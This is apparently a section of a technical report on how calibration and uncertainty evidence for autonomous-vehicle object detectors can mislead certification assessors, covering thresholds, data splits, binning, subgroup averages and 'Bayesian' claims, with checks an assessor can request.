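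Two experts warned that certification so far checks whether evidence conforms to a standard, not whether it is correct. Assessors assume that a manufacturer's documents match the product. A dishonest manufacturer could always submit false documents, but explanation methods can produce incorrect evidence unintentionally. Fresz and colleagues ask who should be responsible in that case. Manufacturers can hardly guarantee that an explanation is correct, and certifiers would need deep knowledge of AI to examine how it was produced.

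An uncertainty report can contain the required calibration table in the required format even though the table was calculated on the wrong bounding boxes. Standards may not prevent this. One expert doubted that committee members have time to keep up with the research. Another expert pointed out that conventional testing lets one test case stand for a whole class of similar cases. For a neural network, it is hard to say which images are similar enough to be treated as one class.

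### Calibrated scores that carry no information

A detector that gives every box a confidence of 0.9 and is right nine times in ten has a calibration error of zero, but its scores don't help an assessor find the boxes that are wrong. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that, for the calibration measures in use, replacing every score with the average score never increases the error and often reduces it, which gives developers an incentive to make scores more uniform. For example, a detector might give 500 boxes a score of 0.95, of which 93% are right, and another 500 a score of 0.65, of which 67% are right. Giving all 1,000 boxes the average score of 0.8 would reduce the calibration error to zero, because 80% of them are right.

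| | Calibration error | AUROC for wrong boxes | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2% | 0.70 | 0.144 |
| Every box at 0.8 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.160 |

An assessor who saw only the calibration error would prefer the useless scores. The other two columns show that these scores are worse, with an AUROC no better than guessing and a larger squared difference between score and outcome.

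Hartline and colleagues propose a calibration measure whose expected error is lowest when the scores are the true probabilities, so misreporting them cannot improve the expected result. The measure splits the scores into two groups at a boundary, squares the gap between the sum of the scores and the number of correct outputs in each group, and averages the result over all boundaries. But a constant score equal to the average precision is also calibrated, so its error also approaches zero as the test set grows. The assessor therefore needs a separate measure of how informative the scores are.

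The simplest check is to require a ranking measure, such as AUROC, alongside every calibration error. For position estimates, the equivalent is the width of the predicted intervals. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) compares the problem to a forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day of the year and is right on average. It therefore considers both the size of the predicted standard deviations for runway points and their calibration.

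A more demanding check is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) shows that if the second model predicts those errors better than the first model's confidence does, the confidence leaves out available information. Keser and Knoll's monitor for missed objects works much like this check, and on KITTI it beat a monitor that used confidence alone.

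### Boxes left out of the count

Calibration error usually covers only boxes above a confidence threshold. Suppose a detector produces 1,000 boxes with confidence above 0.5, averaging 0.9, and 90% of them are right. It also produces 300 boxes with confidence between 0.2 and 0.5, averaging 0.3, and 60% of those are right. With a threshold of 0.5, the calibration error is zero, even though the software has discarded 180 boxes around real objects. With a threshold of 0.2, the error is about 7%.

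*On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) shows that the choice of confidence threshold can determine which detector looks best. Many studies calculate D-ECE on boxes scoring above 0.3 but accuracy on the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image, so the two results describe different sets of boxes. In one comparison of five detectors, the same detector had the worst D-ECE at a threshold of 0.3 and the best at 0.7. In another, Cal-DETR, a detector trained to be well calibrated, came first only at 0.3, and simple temperature scaling did better at every other threshold.

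Including every box can be just as misleading. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, added dummy boxes to the output of real detectors. Each covered one pixel and had a confidence of zero, so it was wrong but perfectly calibrated. The measured calibration error fell, while average precision stayed the same. The effect is large because COCO photographs contain about seven objects on average, and evaluations keep up to 100 boxes for each photograph. If seven real boxes have an average calibration error of 20% and 93 dummies have none, the overall average is 1.4%.

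The steps between the network and the final list of boxes can also change calibration. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that the object scores of Faster R-CNN were too low before these steps and too high after them. A calibration plot made from the earlier scores can therefore show underconfidence when the planner receives overconfident scores.

An assessor can ask for calibration at the exact threshold and stage that the vehicle uses, and for a curve that covers all other thresholds. The report should also give the number of missed objects. Oksuz et al. and Kuzucu et al. both tried a version of this by setting each detector's threshold with a measure that penalises missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes together. One of the best detectors that Kuzucu et al. tested found 77% of the objects, so its calibration figures don't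 cover the other 23%.

Beemelmanns and colleagues measured a D-ECE of 1.0% on boxes with scores above 0.3, so this figure is no evidence about a pedestrian detected with a score of 0.25.

### Calibration and test data from the same recordings

A correction to uncertainty estimates that is fitted to one set of recordings can depend on the particular streets, cameras and weather in them. If the test images come from the same recordings, the correction will appear to work better than it would on other roads. Splitting video frames at random makes this worse, because nearly identical neighbouring frames can end up in both the fitting and test sets.

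Researchers often have to test calibration on the validation set, and sometimes they tune on it as well. Oksuz and colleagues explain that the labels of many public test sets are secret and that the servers holding them report only accuracy. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) split one validation set at random 20 times, each time using 70% to fit the correction and the rest for testing. Repeating the split reduces the effect of chance, but all 20 test sets still come from the same source. Beemelmanns and colleagues split nuScenes in sequence, which keeps most neighbouring frames together, but both parts come from the same two cities and the same kind of sensors.

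Kuzucu and colleagues measured how much the source of the calibration data can matter. They used isotonic regression to correct one detector, fitting one version of the correction on COCO images and another on Objects365, a different photograph collection. They then tested both versions on other COCO images.

| Correction | D-ECE on COCO |
|---|---|
| None | 12.8% |
| Fitted on Objects365 | 14.2% |
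| Fitted on COCO | 1.3% |

They criticize earlier studies for fitting such corrections on the wrong data, which made the corrections look weak. An assessor has reason to worry about the opposite case, in which a developer reports the 1.3% and the vehicle then has to process images from a different source.

Independent tests have given mixed results. Kuzucu and colleagues used images from Objects365 to test corrections fitted on COCO. Isotonic regression slightly increased the error, from 16.4% to 17.2%, on a measure that compares confidence with how well a box fits. Oksuz and colleagues had more success with driving data. They fitted a linear correction on nuImages and tested it on 45,000 images from BDD100K, where it reduced Faster R-CNN's error from 26.5% to 9.8% on a measure that combines precision and fit. A correction can therefore work on a different dataset, but the assessor needs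 to see test results showing that it does.

The assessor should at least require that each drive, and preferably each city and season, stay entirely on one side of the split. A test set that an independent body keeps secret would be a stronger safeguard. Public benchmarks already work this way for accuracy, so their servers could calculate calibration too.

### Averages that hide dangerous conditions

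Good average calibration can hide poor calibration on particular groups, such as nearby cyclists or objects with small bounding boxes, which often include the most distant pedestrians. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) reports that box size biases detectors' confidence. In *Beyond Classification* (2023), two detectors were equally accurate on medium-sized objects, but one was better calibrated on them, so good accuracy on a group doesn't guarantee good calibration.

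The average error also depends on whether it is taken over boxes or over frames. For example, a test set might contain 90 frames of busy daytime traffic, with 20 boxes each and an error of 2%, and 10 frames of a dark road, with two boxes each and an error of 40%. The average error is then 2.4% over boxes and 5.8% over frames. An assessor could not tell from either average that the error on the dark road is 40%.

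In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) tested detectors on infrared drone images of people. For one detector, the average gap between confidence and correctness was 10.5% per box but 8.1% per image, mainly because a few cluttered images contributed many badly calibrated boxes. In the images with the lowest contrast, the per-box average was lower than the per-image average because those images contained many low-confidence false detections, each of which added only a small error.

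The check is to report calibration separately for each condition, with the number of objects and separate recordings behind each figure. Researchers have done this by object size, and Zhang and Su did it by image contrast. An assessor of a car would need combinations such as pedestrians at night within braking distance, but nobody can test every combination. The 2020 study on multivariate calibration divided confidence, both position coordinates, width and height into five ranges each, which gives 3,125 groups, or about three boxes per group in a set of 10,000. It is more practical to take a short list of dangerous conditions from the hazard analysis and collect enough data for each. Sicking and colleagues also mention measures that average only the worst cases, which can reveal a bad group that nobody thought to list.

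### A measure chosen after the results

Whether a detector looks calibrated can depend on the number of bins. Suppose half of its boxes have a score of 0.6 and half have 0.8, and 70% of the boxes in each half are correct. If one bin covers everything from 0.5 to 1, the average score equals the precision and the calibration error is zero. If two bins separate the scores, the error is 10%.

Using more bins can make the measured calibration error misleading. If every box has a different score and its own bin, the precision in each bin is either 0 or 1. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, where the true probabilities lie between one third and two thirds, a forecaster who reports them exactly has a calibration error of at least 33%, while one who always reports 0.5 has an error close to zero. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that changing the number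 of bins can reverse the ranking of two models. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, note that without further assumptions no method can estimate expected calibration error with guaranteed accuracy. They propose comparing outputs with neighbouring scores instead of using bins.

A developer can also change how well calibrated a detector looks by choosing how to define a correct box. Zhang and Su point out that small boxes lose most of their overlap after a tiny shift. Moving a box two pixels sideways and one pixel down leaves an intersection over union of 0.87 if the box measures 32 by 96 pixels, but only 0.30 if it measures 4 by 12. On their drone images, 80% of the matched boxes were correct under the usual overlap rule and 97% under a rule based on distance. If the detector's average confidence were 0.9, it would look overconfident under the first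 rule and underconfident under the second.

The same adjustment can also improve one calibration measure and worsen another. In one test by Kuzucu and colleagues, Platt scaling cut the D-ECE from 12.8% to 0.9% but raised the error from 13.2% to 16.3% on a measure that includes how well the boxes fit. A report that gave only one of these results would be accurate but could mislead an assessor about the effect of the scaling.

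A method can look good because its competitor was poorly trained. On the street scenes of Cityscapes, Cal-DETR had a calibration error (D-ECE) of 8.4%, against 13.8% for the ordinary detector it was based on. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained both for four times as long and on larger images, the ordinary detector had the lower error, at 2.9% against 4.0% for Cal-DETR.

Picking the best of many results makes a detector look better than it is, even when nobody intends to deceive. If 20 versions of a detector all have a true calibration error of 5%, and chance moves each independent measurement by about one percentage point, the lowest measured error will be about 3.1% on average.

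The developer should therefore fix the measure, bins, matching rule, threshold and pass mark in writing before anyone runs the final test. Sicking and colleagues propose this order in their framework, in which engineers set acceptance criteria before choosing and testing an uncertainty method. The assessor can also ask for a list of every version tested, and for the raw boxes, scores and labels in order to recalculate the results with other settings. Zhang and Su did a small version of this check by reporting their results under both the overlap rule and the distance rule. They confirmed the improvement with a third measure, the distance between the centres of the boxes.

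### "Bayesian" as a label

Bayesian 95% intervals are guaranteed to contain the true value 95% of the time, on average over the prior, if the prior and the model are right and the posterior is exact. A road detector meets none of these conditions, since its prior is usually chosen for convenience and practical methods only approximate the posterior.

When dropout is used to estimate uncertainty, the size of the estimate can depend on the chosen dropout rate. Suppose one unit in a network adds 3 metres to the estimated distance of a pedestrian. Under the usual scaling, which keeps the average output the same, this contribution has a standard deviation of 1 metre at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 3 metres at a rate of 0.5. Changing the rate therefore triples the reported uncertainty from this unit without adding any information about the pedestrian.

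The word "probabilistic" can create the same false confidence. In *Can We Trust You?*, Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019) found that a lidar detector that predicted a probability distribution for each box gave badly calibrated uncertainties until they corrected them. Oksuz and colleagues tested whether two camera detectors that predict variances for their boxes could distinguish images without any familiar objects from ordinary ones. A score based on one minus the confidence had an AUROC of 0.94 for both detectors, while the predicted variances reached only 0.85 to 0.88. Variance heads are not designed to recognise unfamiliar images, so they may still be useful for estimating position uncertainty. But the result shows that a developer has to test an estimate on the task for which the safety case uses it.

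An assessor can ask which prior, approximation and settings the developer used, and which data it tuned them on. The method should then undergo the same independent tests as any other, including a comparison with the confidence scores of a single recalibrated network. In such comparisons, the simpler method has sometimes performed better. The assessor can also delete the word "Bayesian" from the safety case and check whether each claim still has support. The developer still has to provide evidence for any claim that does not.
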